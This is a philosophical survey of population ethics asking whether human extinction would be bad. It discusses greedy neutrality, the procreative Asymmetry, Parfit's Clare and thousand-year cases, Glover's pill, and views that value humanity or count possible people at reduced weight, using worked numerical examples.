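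But that concern does not help if later people's lives would be only just good. Suppose that Survival is (5, 1, 1), and compare it with (1, 4, 4). The worst-off person has 1 in both, but in (1, 4, 4) the next worst-off has 4 rather than 1, and the total is higher. Even someone who gives absolute priority to the worst off should therefore prefer (1, 4, 4). By neutrality, (1, 4, 4) is no better than Extinction at (1, –, –), so Survival is no better than Extinction either. It seems very strange that whether killing someone makes the world worse should depend on how good other people's lives would be a century later.

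### Broome's climate example and Steele's comparison

Broome makes a closely related point about climate change in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*. He cites an estimate that it would cause about 7 million deaths a year by 2100 if the world did little to limit it. Climate change will also affect how many people are ever born, because those who die young will have no descendants and mass migration will alter birth rates. Small changes in population can persist indefinitely, so the total effect may be very large. If all these additions and subtractions of people are neutral in the greedy sense, they will probably cancel the badness of the deaths, and climate change will not be bad overall, a conclusion Broome thinks is absurd.

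Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, comes closer to this test because she applies greedy neutrality to Parfit's three outcomes. She is replying to Kieran Setiya, who argued that if neutrality is correct, small risks of extinction do not overwhelm every other moral concern. Steele agrees that on this view there is no large gap between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone. But on this view peace and extinction are plausibly incommensurable too, even though peace is an enormous gain for people alive now and gives excellent lives to those who come later. She finds this more disturbing than the demands that concern for future people might place on us.

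Steele thinks Broome exaggerates the problem in his climate example. Neutrality would be less greedy if its defenders compared populations of the same size by their total welfare, whoever was in them. A policy that changed who was born, but not how many, could then be better or worse. This reply helps with many policies, but it doesn't help much with extinction, which greatly changes the number of people.

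Under greedy neutrality, we may still have to take seriously large sacrifices for the long-term future. According to Steele's seminar abstract, a large enough expected number of good future lives can offset, though not outweigh, extreme deterioration in present lives. Making such a sacrifice would be neither better nor worse than refusing. Setiya's hope that neutrality would bring ethics back to common sense therefore seems misplaced.

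### Living with greedy neutrality

Rabinowicz defends greedy neutrality by distinguishing two senses of "neutral". In the stronger sense, a neutral thing leaves the value of the world exactly as it was, so a harm combined with it must still make things worse. In the weaker sense, a neutral thing merely makes the world neither better nor worse. Happy additions are neutral in the weaker sense, which doesn't imply that we can ignore them. This seems logically right, but it gives up one of the main attractions of neutrality, that we could judge a disaster without estimating its effects on population.

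Adding a happy person doesn't involve a clash of values like the student's, so Rabinowicz also tries to explain why it should be incommensurable with not adding her. On his analysis, one outcome is better than another if everyone is required to prefer it, and two outcomes are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. If extinction and survival are on a par, neither a person who prefers that humanity survive nor one who prefers that it not survive is making a mistake. That is some comfort to people who care about survival, but it does not let them say that extinction is worse.

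Broome's alternative is that there is at most one level of lifetime welfare at which adding a person is neutral, and that adding people above it makes the world better. In the worked example, humanity's continuation is better than the catastrophe if the neutral level is below about 71.8 good life-years, since the good later lives are worth 70 each and the survival of present people adds 320 billion. But Broome believes that the level is vague, and Rabinowicz points out that a wide enough range of vagueness would make it indeterminate whether large changes in population are good or bad. Broome says that we cannot yet make sound judgments about the value of population.

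Values other than welfare might seem to offer an easier solution. Holtug meant his case to concern only people's welfare, but Knutsson objects that readers may dislike extinction in it because they value the species, its traditions or its knowledge. One can value these things and still hold that adding a happy person makes nothing better. Frick (2020) takes this approach in *On the survival of humanity*, arguing that we should sustain humanity because it has value in itself, not because doing so would increase the number of happy lives.

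Mogensen warns that greedy neutrality might cancel such values too. Compare one person at welfare level 5 with an outcome in which that person has 6 and someone else has 1. The second outcome contains a benefit and a neutral addition, but it is not better. If it were, an outcome in which both people have 5 would also be better than one person at 5, because 5 and 5 is better than 6 and 1, and neutrality rules that out. Billions of neutral additions might also cancel the benefit of art or the species surviving. Whether they do depends on how large the value is and how it combines with welfare. Frick may have a partial answer, since a reason to respond appropriately to something valuable need not be a reason to maximize a total.

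### The distant planet

McMahan has a related objection to the Asymmetry, which concerns starting a population rather than ending one. In a case that Roberts discusses, we can populate a distant planet with a vast number of people. Most would, with statistical certainty, have lives well worth living, and a much smaller number would have bad lives. McMahan argues that if only the bad lives count, we must leave the planet empty. He thinks we should populate it, so he rejects the claim that there is no reason to create happy people.

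Roberts agrees that populating the planet must at least be permissible, but she doesn't think this requires happy lives to outweigh miserable ones. She looks at the choice from each possible person's position. Nobody knows in advance who would be miserable, so with the proportions in the worked example, each person would have a 99 percent chance of a life worth +70 and a 1 percent chance of one worth −70. Roberts thinks the gamble is worth taking for each of them.

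She compares this with a parent whose child will have a life worth zero unless the parent acts. Acting will very probably make the child's life much better, but it might make that life worth less than zero. Most people would allow the parent to take a good enough gamble, and would not call it wrong afterwards if it turned out badly.

The comparison is imperfect because the child exists whatever the parent does and stands to gain from the gamble, while on Roberts's own view the loss of never existing does not count against an outcome. Roberts can reply that she claims only that taking the gamble on behalf of possible people is permissible, as is not creating them. A more serious difficulty arises if we know who the victims would be. If settlers knew that children conceived in a certain region would be miserable, and could not prevent some people from having children there, they could no longer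 say that the gamble was good for each child.

Roberts thinks that the world with the miserable people in it is worse than the one in which the planet stays empty, but that it is still permissible to populate the planet. The same ranking would make a childless ending better than humanity's continuation in the worked example. So Roberts accepts a conclusion about outcomes that Mogensen tries to avoid, but denies that this makes it wrong to have children.

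Christopher Meacham, whose reply Knutsson reports, is willing to accept even the prohibition in a simpler case. A deity can create one of two worlds, both full of happy people who will reproduce forever. One world also contains two more people, one extremely happy and one whose life is barely not worth living. On Meacham's theory, the deity should leave these two out, and Meacham does not find this counterintuitive when extinction is not involved. Knutsson suggests adding 100,000 happy people for each miserable one. This would be closer to Holtug's case, and many people would probably find it harder to accept that the deity should leave them all out.

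### Thomas on choice and uncertainty

*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) develops a theory about what people ought to choose. It starts from a case called Mixed Addition. Adam, who represents the current generation, has a life worth 10. We can create no one else, or we can create Eve and Cain, who will have good lives, and Abel, whose life will be worth −1. Abel would have a complaint if we created him, and nobody would have a complaint if we didn't, so it might seem that we should create no one.

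Thomas doubts this, drawing on Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an action and reasons that only justify it. Self-defense, for example, can justify hitting an attacker without requiring anyone to do so. Similarly, the good lives of Eve and Cain might justify creating them even though Abel's life will be bad, but they do not require us to do so.

In Thomas's version of the theory, one compares two options by adding up three things. The first is the difference in the total welfare of necessary people. The second is the difference in welfare between people who exist only in one option and an equal number who exist only in the other. The third is the welfare of any extra people in the option with more people, which counts against that option if their lives would be bad but not in its favor if their lives would be good.

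In the worked example, present people get 320 billion more life-years if humanity continues than if the catastrophe happens. All 100 billion later people are excess people, and their total welfare is positive, so it does not count. We therefore ought to prevent the catastrophe. If the alternative is a childless ending, present people are equally well off either way, and we may choose either continuing or ending. The catastrophe would be preferable only if later misery exceeded later happiness by more than 320 billion life-years, which would require about 52.3 billion of the 100 billion later people to be miserable. Under the simple additive version of the Asymmetry, the threshold was 4.6 billion.

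How uncertainty is treated also makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that all 100 billion later people will be happy and a 10 percent chance that all of them will be miserable. One might evaluate each future separately and then take the average, weighted by probability. The good future would be only 320 billion better than the catastrophe, because later happiness counts for nothing, while the bad future would be 6,680 billion worse. On average, continuing would be worse by 380 billion, so the catastrophe would be preferable.

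Thomas instead adds up the expected welfare of the later people before deciding whether their lives count against creating them. Here the expected total is 5,600 billion life-years, so they do not count against it, and continuing is better by 320 billion. He derives this method from three principles. Under the first, we may switch the results of heads and tails for a single person if we do so under both options. Under the second, we may swap two people's positions within the same state. Under the third, we should treat a choice the same way if we multiply the number of people and keep the pattern of their interests. Together, these principles determine what to do under uncertainty once we know what to do without it.

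The theory avoids the ranking problem from the earlier test, but it makes "ought to choose" non-transitive. We ought to choose Survival at (5, 5, 5) over Extinction at (1, –, –), and Happier successors at (1, 10, 10) over Survival, yet we are not required to choose Happier successors over Extinction. Thomas accepts this result and suggests borrowing methods from voting theory, where majority preferences can also form cycles. Someone who finds non-transitivity unacceptable for choices will find it even less acceptable in a ranking of which outcomes are better.

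Thomas calls this version of the Asymmetry hard because, on this view, creating good lives cannot justify harm to people who exist anyway. On a softer version, happy descendants might justify some sacrifice by the present generation. The long-term future matters on both versions, since almost any asymmetric theory supports efforts to make bad future lives fewer and less bad.

### Frick's conditional reasons

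Frick tries to explain the Asymmetry with what Steele calls conditional reasons for giving people welfare. These work like reasons to keep promises. You have a reason to keep a promise you have made, but no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Similarly, if a person exists, there is a reason to make her life go well, but that does not give anyone a reason to create her. Creating someone with a miserable life is like making a promise you know you will break.

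This explains why the two halves of the Asymmetry belong together, but it does not immediately answer Holtug. Humanity breaks a billion such promises if it continues and none if it ends childlessly. Frick must either give a further reason why the 99 billion good lives may justify the risk or appeal to the value of humanity itself. His rejection of the Decomposition Principle is compatible with either response but does not supply one.

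Frick suggests in later work, discussed by Mogensen, that whether one outcome is better than another can depend on what other options are available. In Broome's example, Alone would be better than Equal shares if those were the only two options. Adding someone at level 1 would be no worse than Alone if those were the only two options, but it would be unjust, and so worse, if Equal shares were also possible. This breaks the chain of comparisons that makes neutrality greedy. It could also let Frick say that Survival is better than Extinction when nobody can bring about Happier successors.

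Mogensen replies that outcomes can arise without anyone choosing them, in which case no unjust decision could explain why Broome's comparisons fail. Mogensen's direct argument against Holtug depends on the same kind of chain of comparisons. A defender who rejects such chains to conclude that the catastrophe is bad after all can no longer use one to show that a childless ending is not better than continuing.

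### From "better" to "permissible"

Someone who rejects all these replies and expects enough future misery to outweigh the loss to everyone now alive will conclude that a sudden catastrophe would be better than humanity's continuation. It does not follow that she may cause one, because that also requires the principle that it is permissible to bring about the best outcome by any means, which most people reject. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient for organs that would save five others, even if one death is better than five. Mogensen assumes only that the value of outcomes has some bearing on what we ought to do, and allows that other things may matter too.

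The Asymmetry is about creating people. Broome uses "subtracting" to mean not bringing into existence someone who would otherwise have existed, and notes that removing someone who already exists would be killing. Each of the eight billion people alive now could object to being killed, however much misery it prevented for others, and nothing in the Asymmetry removes that objection.

Even someone who judged acts only by their outcomes would have good reason not to try to kill everyone. A childless ending would prevent the same future misery without taking 320 billion life-years from anyone. The attempt might also leave survivors. If 1 percent survived and humanity recovered, it would have taken 316.8 billion life-years and prevented no later misery. With a one-in-ten chance of complete success, it would be worthwhile on the additive calculation only if more than 45 billion miserable people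 would otherwise live. But these reasons depend on the facts, and they would not apply to someone who was certain of success and had no gentler option. The total view has the same problem if the future would be bad enough. In both cases, people's rights, or what they could reasonably object to, give a firmer reason not to kill them.

The ranking could still affect less extreme decisions, such as how much governments should spend on colonizing space and on stopping asteroids and comets from hitting the Earth. Knutsson gives these examples in unfinished work on human extinction and thinks the money would do more good elsewhere. The two differ, because an asteroid would kill people who have a claim to protection whatever one thinks of their descendants, while space colonies would do little for most people now alive and would mainly allow more people to live later.

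## Whether extinction that harms no one would be bad

If people freely stop having children and do not mind being the last, extinction harms no one alive. In two thought experiments, extinction also benefits the living, so nobody who ever exists is worse off because of it. The total view can still imply that such an extinction is bad. Most of the person-affecting views described so far cannot, and some imply that people should choose it.

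### Endings that benefit everyone alive

Parfit begins his last essay by supposing that we discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that makes us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. He asks whether that would be bad, and whether they would have acted wrongly.

In Jonathan Glover's case, a pill makes everyone now alive as well off as possible but also infertile. Roberts represents each person's welfare with the following numbers.

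| | Many people refuse the pill | Everyone takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 | 10 |
| Many later people | 10 | Never exist |

Roberts admits it is hard to imagine people being better off when nobody can have a baby or enjoy anyone else's. If Scheffler is right about the last generation, they would lose much more than that. We have to suppose that the pill's benefits outweigh all these losses.

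According to Parfit's narrow principles, nothing can be worse or wrong if it is worse for no one, so nothing is bad about either ending. On the present-people view, both endings are improvements. On Thomas's version of the Asymmetry, people even ought to take the pill, because it benefits those who exist either way and the happiness of extra people gives no reason to refuse it.

Which outcome the total view favors depends on how many people would otherwise live. Suppose the eight billion people in the worked example could each have 1,000 good years left instead of 40. Together they would have 8,000 billion good years, compared with a net 7,180 billion if humanity continues, so the total view would favor the childless ending. With 112 billion later people instead of 100 billion, it would favor continuing. Parfit has a much longer future in mind. If 100 trillion people would otherwise live,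 with the same mix of good and bad lives, continuing would yield more than 850 times as many net good years as the childless ending.

### What Clare's case proves

Parfit rejects the narrow principles because of the case of Clare, who can conceive a child now who will die at 40, or wait two months and have a different child who will live to 80. He compares her with Ruth and Sarah. Ruth is already pregnant, and a painless treatment would let her child live to 80 instead of 40. She acts wrongly if she refuses it, because refusing is much worse for her child. Sarah can only have children who will die at 40. Most people think it is permissible for her to have a child, since its life would probably be well worth living.

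If Clare does not wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. So if Clare acts wrongly and Sarah does not, it must be because Clare could have had a different child with a longer life, not because she harms her child or violates its rights. Whether she acts wrongly therefore depends partly on someone who will never exist if she does not wait.

One might fall back on a weaker principle, that an outcome is worse in one way if it is worse for people, and allow that other things can matter too. Parfit tests it with three outcomes, each containing two people. The numbers are the ages they live to.

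| Outcome | Mary | Kate | Ruth | Jill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70 | 50 | – | – |
| E | – | 60 | 25 | – |
| F | – | – | 30 | 10 |

Kate is the only person who exists in both D and E, and she lives longer in E, so the weaker principle favors E over D. Ruth is the only person who exists in both E and F, and she lives longer in F, so the principle favors F over E. Yet D is obviously the best of the three. The principle goes wrong because it leaves out Mary's 70 years and Jill's ten, since each of them exists in only one of the outcomes compared.

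None of this implies that more people would be better, because each comparison is between equal numbers of people. Thomas's theory, for example, gets these cases right without giving any weight to the happiness of extra people.

Parfit's own explanation of Clare's case does extend to extinction. He says that a person who comes into existence with a good life receives an "existential benefit", even though never existing would not have been worse for them. Under his Wide Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even if the two outcomes contain different people. Clare's first child gets 40 years of life, which is a smaller benefit than the 80 years the other child would have got. In the same way, the thousand-year lives would be much less good for the people who live them than humanity's survival would be for the many people who would come later. McMahan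 had described a similar principle in 1981, on which an act can be worse for people just because another act would have been better for people, even if nobody is left to complain.

The Wide Principle is attractive because it explains both cases in the same way while keeping the idea that what matters is what is good for people. But Clare's case supports it only if no other theory explains that case equally well. Parfit thought the principle had to count both the total benefit to everyone and the size of the benefit to each person. With only 100 billion later people, the thousand-year lives do better in both respects. With 100 trillion, the thousand-year lives are each about 14 times as long as later lives, but together they provide less than one 850th as much total benefit as the larger future. Parfit believed that a much greater total can outweigh a slightly greater benefit to each person,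 but he gave no rule for cases like this one, though presumably he would have favored the larger future.

Even if the childless ending would be worse, choosing it may not be wrong. David Boonin, whose position Parfit discusses, accepts that some acts make things much worse without being worse for anyone, but denies that such acts can be wrong. Parfit replies that it is wrong to make things much worse when an alternative would be worse for no one, violate no one's rights and have no other moral flaw. This seems right about Clare, who only has to wait two months. It does not settle the thousand-year case, because the alternative there is much worse for everyone alive: in the example above, each person would give up 960 good years so that others could live.

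Parfit calls the long-lived people's choice wrong anyway. Later in the essay, however, he allows that we may be required to give smaller benefits to existing people rather than larger ones to possible people, even if this makes things go worse. He suggests, for example, that we might have to give a dying man of 70 one more year of life, even if we could instead ensure that the next person born lived 20 years longer than the one who would otherwise be born. Someone who takes this view could agree with Parfit that the thousand-year lives would be a terrible outcome and still doubt that anyone must refuse them.

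### McMahan's explanation

McMahan believes that human extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes, and he uses Glover's pill to explain why. He argues that if taking the pill is bad even though it benefits everyone alive, it must be bad because of the people who could have had good lives and now never will. As Roberts reconstructs it, his explanation is that merely possible people matter for their own sakes and not only because their happiness would add to a total, that they matter even in outcomes in which they never exist, and that coming into existence with a good life benefits the person who has it.

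McMahan is explaining a belief he already holds, and someone who sees nothing wrong with the pill has no such belief to explain. Others who think the pill is bad might explain it by the loss of humanity, or of its unfinished achievements, rather than the loss of benefits to particular people.

McMahan also offers an argument for people who do not share his starting point. Nearly everyone agrees that there is a strong reason not to create a child whose life would be miserable. That child does not exist, and never will if we act rightly, so possible people can evidently give us reasons. A happy life matters as much to the person who would live it as a miserable life does to the person who would suffer it, so by the same reasoning there should be a reason to create a happy child.

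McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, develops this argument in reply to Christopher Belshaw. Belshaw argues that we should not start a life that would be so bad that we should end it as soon as it began. He also sees that the same reasoning seems to apply to good lives, and McMahan agrees. If we have a reason to save a newborn whose life will be good, we should also have a reason to create such a person.

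Belshaw tries to block this step by claiming that death is bad only for those who want to go on living. Newborns cannot yet want this, so on his view there is no reason to save the newborn for its own sake. McMahan answers that newborns cannot want to die either, so by the same standard death could not be good for a newborn facing a life of agony. Belshaw can reply that suffering is bad whether or not anyone wants in advance to avoid it, but McMahan says that pleasure should then be good even if no one wants it in advance.

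Parfit makes a similar argument about a man called Sam, who would suffer for 50 years if he existed. It would be bad for Sam to exist, although never existing would not have been better for him, since there would have been no Sam. Parfit thinks that anyone who accepts this must also accept that a happy life can be good for someone who would otherwise never have lived. At most, we might have stronger reasons to prevent harm than to give benefits. McMahan reaches a similar conclusion, a weaker asymmetry on which we have some reason to create a happy person but a stronger reason not to create an equally miserable one.

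### Roberts's reply

Roberts accepts all three parts of McMahan's explanation but thinks he also needs to show a fourth, that missing out on a good life by never existing counts against an outcome in roughly the same way as a similar loss to someone who exists. She denies this. On her loss distinction thesis, a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists, or will exist, in that outcome.

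The thesis breaks the parity between the two children.

| Child | Outcome in which the child loses | Does the child exist in it? | Does the loss count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miserable | The child is born | Yes | Yes |
| Happy | The child is never born | No | No |

The two children matter equally, but only one of the losses matters. Roberts can therefore reject McMahan's conclusion without claiming that possible people have a lower moral status. Applied to the pill, the thesis implies that the ten units each later person misses do not count against taking it, because those people would not exist. The two units that each living person loses if many refuse the pill can count, because living people exist in both outcomes.

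Roberts supports the thesis with an example about a kitten. If she abuses a kitten, she cannot make up for it by bringing a happy kitten into existence, or even 20 of them. Most people would agree. But the example supports only the claim that creating happy animals does not compensate for cruelty to an existing one. Someone can accept that claim and still think that, when there is no victim, a world with another happy kitten is slightly better.

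Clare's case is harder for Roberts, who derives her thesis from the idea that one outcome can be worse than another only if someone who exists in the worse one would have done better in some available outcome. Clare's first child could not have done better, since that child's only alternative was never to exist. If nobody else is affected, it follows that conceiving the child now is no worse than waiting. Roberts could avoid this conclusion if, for example, doctors could have cured the child, but in Parfit's version they cannot. She would therefore have to revise her condition or accept a conclusion about Clare that most people reject.

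Roberts also says that, other things being equal, a world with an extra happy person is exactly as good as one without. Broome showed that this claim leads to a contradiction if it applies without restriction. Roberts therefore applies it only when no available outcome would be better still for the extra person. This makes the ranking of two outcomes depend on what else people could bring about. Parfit rejects this, because saving ten lives is better than saving five whether or not anyone can save them. He accepts that the other options can affect which acts are right, but not how good the outcomes are.

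McMahan assumes that missing out on existence counts as a loss against the outcome in which it happens, Roberts assumes that it does not, and neither has proved their assumption. Roberts is open about this. She aims to show that her thesis is credible and not arbitrary, so that McMahan cannot simply assume it is false. The parity argument succeeds against people who deny that merely possible people can give us any reasons, since that denial would also remove the reason not to create Sam. But it fails against Roberts, because she can explain why Sam's suffering counts.

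### How strong the reason would have to be

McMahan also raises a difficulty for his own explanation in a 2024 paper that Roberts quotes. He asks how strong the reason to create a well-off person is. If it is weak, so are the reason to create a better-off person instead of a worse-off one and the reason to prevent extinction. If it is strong, it explains why extinction would be so bad, but it also supports a duty to have children far more often than most people would accept.

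Someone might answer the first half by saying that a reason that is weak for one life could become very strong for 100 billion. But this wouldn't solve the problem with Clare, who is choosing between having one child and having another, and whose reason to wait seems fairly strong. It also requires adding up many small reasons, which not every moral theory allows.

The second half has less force if people's freedom to decide whether to have children matters. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that many people deny any duty to create happy children at least partly because they think prospective parents should decide for themselves. If so, the common belief that nobody has to have a child is poor evidence that a happy child's life would give no reason to create it. There might be a strong reason to create the child but no duty to do so, as with donating a kidney. But this reply applies equally to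 the people offered Glover's pill. If each of them may refuse to have children, it is hard to see why it would be wrong for all of them to refuse, however bad the result.

Roberts has a related worry about the harm survival could require. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, it should be worse than survival even when humanity can survive only by making many existing people miserable. She mentions that she could have had a third child. Few people think she should have done so if it would have made her other two children's lives much worse.

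### Whether possible people have claims

Finneron-Burns argues that a contractualist cannot object to extinction on behalf of people who never exist, because they bear no burden. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that avoiding burdens is at most half of what people have an interest in, since they also have an interest in receiving benefits. If we create someone with a good life, she will be glad of it, and we can take account of her interest by looking at the outcome in which she exists, without having to imagine her complaining in the outcome in which she doesn't.

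Beard and Kaczmarek distinguish claims to be made better off from claims to exist, and allow the first kind to take priority. They avoid saying that never existing is equivalent to having a life worth zero. If it were, each of the countless people we never create would have as strong a complaint as someone forced to live such a life. Almost anything we do affects who is born, so somebody could reasonably reject almost any moral principle, and contractualists would have no principles left.

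They also reject Finneron-Burns's argument that existence is only a condition for having interests, not an interest itself. They point out that nobody has an interest in a miserable existence, but Finneron-Burns would presumably agree that we can wrong a person by creating her with a miserable life. In their view, a person's interest is in the kind of life she would have.

Parfit adds that avoiding complaints is only part of morality. One can avoid giving anyone a reason to complain by doing nothing, but can give people a reason to be grateful only by doing something good for them. He thinks avoiding complaints may be more important, but regards this as a difference of degree.

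It is unclear how far such claims would count against harmless extinction. Contractualists usually compare people's claims one at a time. In Glover's case, each living person gains two units from the pill and each possible person would gain ten from existing. The possible people have the stronger claim unless claims to be made better off have more than five times as much weight as claims to exist. In the thousand-year case, each living person would gain 960 years, while each possible person could have only about 70, so each living person would have the stronger claim even if both kinds of claim had equal weight. Beard and Kaczmarek's theory might therefore imply that Glover's ending is wrong but that Parfit's is permissible, even though Parfit called it wrong.

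They do not claim to have refuted their opponents, and accept that a contractualist may consistently deny that possible people have any claims.

### Humanity as something to preserve

Frick accepts that adding happy people makes nothing better, and explains the badness of extinction in another way. He thinks rejecting this idea would have strange consequences in ordinary life. When governments decide how much to spend on safer roads, for example, they count the welfare of the people saved but not that of their descendants, although the descendants' welfare would eventually add up to far more. Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that this practice supports Frick, because governments ignore descendants with bad lives as well as those with good ones, while his idea covers only the good ones. A simpler explanation for the practice is that nobody knows what the descendants' lives will be like.

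Frick proposes that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art, a culture or a natural wonder may be. The appropriate response to such a thing is to want it to survive. Wanting humanity to survive doesn't require wanting as many people as possible, just as someone who values tigers can want the species to survive without wanting as many tigers as possible. Frick writes that we have reason to ensure that humanity survives "in a flourishing state", and he accepts that this reason could give way if future lives would not be worth living.

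On this view, both harmless endings destroy something valuable. The thousand-year lives only postpone the loss, and they would be regrettable even if they contained more happiness than the history they replaced. Frick therefore has to reject the narrow claim that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone.

Finneron-Burns argues in *'Humanity'* that what would have to survive depends on what people value when they value humanity. Many philosophers seem to have in mind something beyond all the humans who are alive. If what they value is a culture or a capacity for reason, successors of another species might preserve it.

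### Unfinished projects and past sacrifices

*Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops a remark by Jonathan Bennett, who denied that the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them but still felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon". Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, but most of their scientific and political progress is recent. Knutzen suggests that extinction would be bad because it would leave scientific, political and similar projects unfinished.

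Knutzen distinguishes the value of continuing something from the value of making progress toward a goal. Art may be worth continuing forever, but it has no point at which it would be finished. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and later generations can get closer to it. Knutzen thinks only progress toward a goal gives his argument its distinctive force, and only if the goal is worth reaching. He thinks justice can't support the argument in this way. Feeding everyone may be more urgent than exploring space, but it is a reason to treat people well if they exist, while discovering whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason for humanity to go on.

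Knutzen argues that completing science would make humanity's history more meaningful, even if it made nobody happier. Suppose humanity could either survive for a long time with little cultural progress or survive for a shorter time and reach its full potential. Average welfare is the same in both futures, so the longer one contains more total welfare, but someone could still reasonably prefer the shorter one. He compares the generations to runners in a relay race, who share in the victory even if they have left the track before the end.

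One objection is that a pattern spread over thousands of years might be worth nothing to anybody. Knutzen imagines people forming a chain of lights that would look beautiful from space, although nobody will ever see it and the people forming it get nothing out of it. The chain would be pointless, but he replies that science is different because its participants pursue something valuable and find meaning in taking part. This reply relies partly on value for the participants, and someone who thinks all value is value for people will not see why progress matters beyond that.

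Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, objects that if the meaning of a shared history is like the meaning of an individual life, it gives us reasons to prevent extinction that differ substantially from the ones Knutzen describes. This is plausible because people find meaning in friendship and in making music without trying to finish either. If the same is true of humanity as a whole, Knutzen has no special reason to emphasize projects with an end.

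Even if Knutzen is right, his argument does not always count against a harmless ending. Eight billion people who lived for a thousand years might take science further than their short-lived descendants would have, and they would not need to spend decades training each new generation. Once the projects were finished, or could go no further, this reason to continue would disappear. The argument counts more strongly against Glover's pill, which makes people happier without giving them longer to work.

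Even a unanimous decision to die out might wrong people who are already dead. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that our ancestors gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, and that ending humanity would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. This argument satisfies the requirement that a wrong act must wrong someone. Parfit thought some of the clearest examples of wronging people without making them worse off involve the dead.

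But the dead probably cannot demand so much. Most people who made sacrifices for posterity were probably thinking of their children, their country or the next few generations, and many of the people they hoped to help have already benefited. A soldier who died to protect his children did not die in vain if his distant descendants take Glover's pill. The argument is stronger for people who worked for humanity's very long future, but there have been fewer of them. The argument also would have given the first humans no reason to continue the species, since no ancestors had sacrificed anything for them.

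### Weighing humanity against welfare

Fanciullo (2024) argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* that all such values will eventually conflict with the welfare of future people, and that nobody can say in a principled way how to resolve this. Extinction would surely be better than survival if everyone in the future would be miserable forever, while survival would be better if all their lives would be barely worth living. He imagines a long series of outcomes between these two, each with one more bad life and one fewer good life than the one before.

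Suppose that 100 billion people will live later, each with a lifetime welfare of either +1 or −1. On the total view, survival stops being better than extinction when half of them have bad lives. Anyone who also values humanity for its own sake should accept a somewhat larger share of bad lives. If humanity is worth 10 billion units of welfare, survival is better until 55 billion people have bad lives and 45 billion have good ones. But it is unclear why humanity should be worth 10 billion units rather than one billion or 30 billion.

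Fanciullo thinks there are two answers to the question of when survival stops being better than extinction, and that both are unattractive. If it stops being better as soon as there is slightly more misery than happiness, the value of humanity makes almost no practical difference, and it seems strange to call that value important. If it stops being better only when misery exceeds happiness by some larger amount, any particular amount looks arbitrary.

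A defender might reply that survival and extinction are incommensurable over part of the series, as Einstein's and Bach's genius may be (an example Fanciullo takes from Parfit). Fanciullo answers that the same problem then arises elsewhere in the series, because some outcome must still be the first that is definitely worse than extinction.

He makes a large concession when he grants that such a point may exist even if we cannot find it, and that he has not shown these views to be false. People who care about both fairness and welfare cannot say exactly how much welfare a given improvement in fairness is worth, but few conclude that fairness has no value. The total view is also less precise than it looks, because to find the halfway point its defenders have to know which lives are worth living and how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering.

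Fanciullo recommends the total view as the simpler alternative, but this will not appeal to someone who turned to humanity's value because she gives no weight to adding happy lives. If she adds up the values in the worked example, however, the later misery counts for 70 billion life-years and the later happiness for nothing, so she can prefer humanity's continuation to a childless ending only if she thinks humanity's survival outweighs that misery.

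Fanciullo sets aside any loss to living people, but the thousand-year case includes one. For humanity to continue, the eight billion people alive would have to give up a total of 7,680 billion life-years. Someone who thinks humanity's survival is worth 100 billion life-years should reject the choice to have no children if living people would lose nothing by humanity continuing, but should approve of the thousand-year lives.

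## How little weight on possible people changes the verdict

Most of the views compared so far count a possible person's happiness either fully or not at all, but a view could also give it partial weight. *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, by Pummer, discusses the Global Burden of Disease study, which helps governments set public health priorities. Pummer asks whether the study should count years of good life lost by never existing as well as years lost by dying early, and whether it should give them equal weight. Someone might reasonably answer that both losses count but early death counts for more.

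### Counting possible people for less

Parfit calls this kind of position a Two-Tier View. On such a view, the benefit of coming to exist counts for less than an equal benefit to someone who would exist anyway. Parfit cites *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* (McMahan 2012) for the view. In that paper, McMahan asks how to weigh the benefit of existing against comparable benefits to people who already exist.

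One of Parfit's examples makes the Two-Tier View attractive. Either Tom and Dick each live to 40, or Tom lives to 80 and Dick never exists. The total is 80 years in both cases, but most people think the second outcome is better. On the Two-Tier View, it is better because Tom's extra 40 years count for more than Dick's 40. Parfit prefers another explanation, that it is better for the same total benefit to go to fewer people.

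He rejects the Two-Tier View because of the following case, in which the numbers are the ages people live to.

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | – |
| B | 80 | – | 60 |
| C | – | 60 | 80 |

Suppose the benefit of existing has half the usual weight. Moving from A to B gives Tom 20 more years and replaces Dick's 80 years with Harry's 60. That loss of 20 years counts as only 10, so B is better than A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B and A is better than C. Parfit thinks the three outcomes are obviously equally good.

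In the case of extinction, one can avoid this circle by giving full weight to people alive now and less weight to everyone else, whichever outcomes one is comparing. The ranking then depends on the date, since people gain full weight when they are born. Parfit objects to that too, because he thinks an outcome that was once better than another cannot later become worse.

In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Chappell argues that it is good for what he calls awesome lives to come into existence. There usually seems to be no duty to create them, which he attributes to how much it would demand of the parents. But he thinks creating a person is less important than saving one. On his hybrid view, we have strong person-directed reasons to care about people who exist anyway, and weaker impersonal reasons to bring more good lives into the world. Having a baby is therefore no substitute for rescuing a drowning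 child, but a flourishing future is still better than an empty planet.

### The break-even weight

In the worked example, a sudden catastrophe takes 320 billion life-years from people alive now and prevents a net 6,860 billion later ones. If a possible person's year counts for a fraction *w* of a living person's, the total loss in billions is

320 + 6,860*w*.

The later lives make up most of this loss if *w* is greater than 320/6,860, or about 4.7 percent. At that weight, a year of a possible person's life counts as much as 17 days of a living person's. A slightly lower weight, 4.6 percent, is enough to support Parfit's judgment that the difference between 99 percent of people dying and everyone dying is greater than the difference between peace and 99 percent dying.

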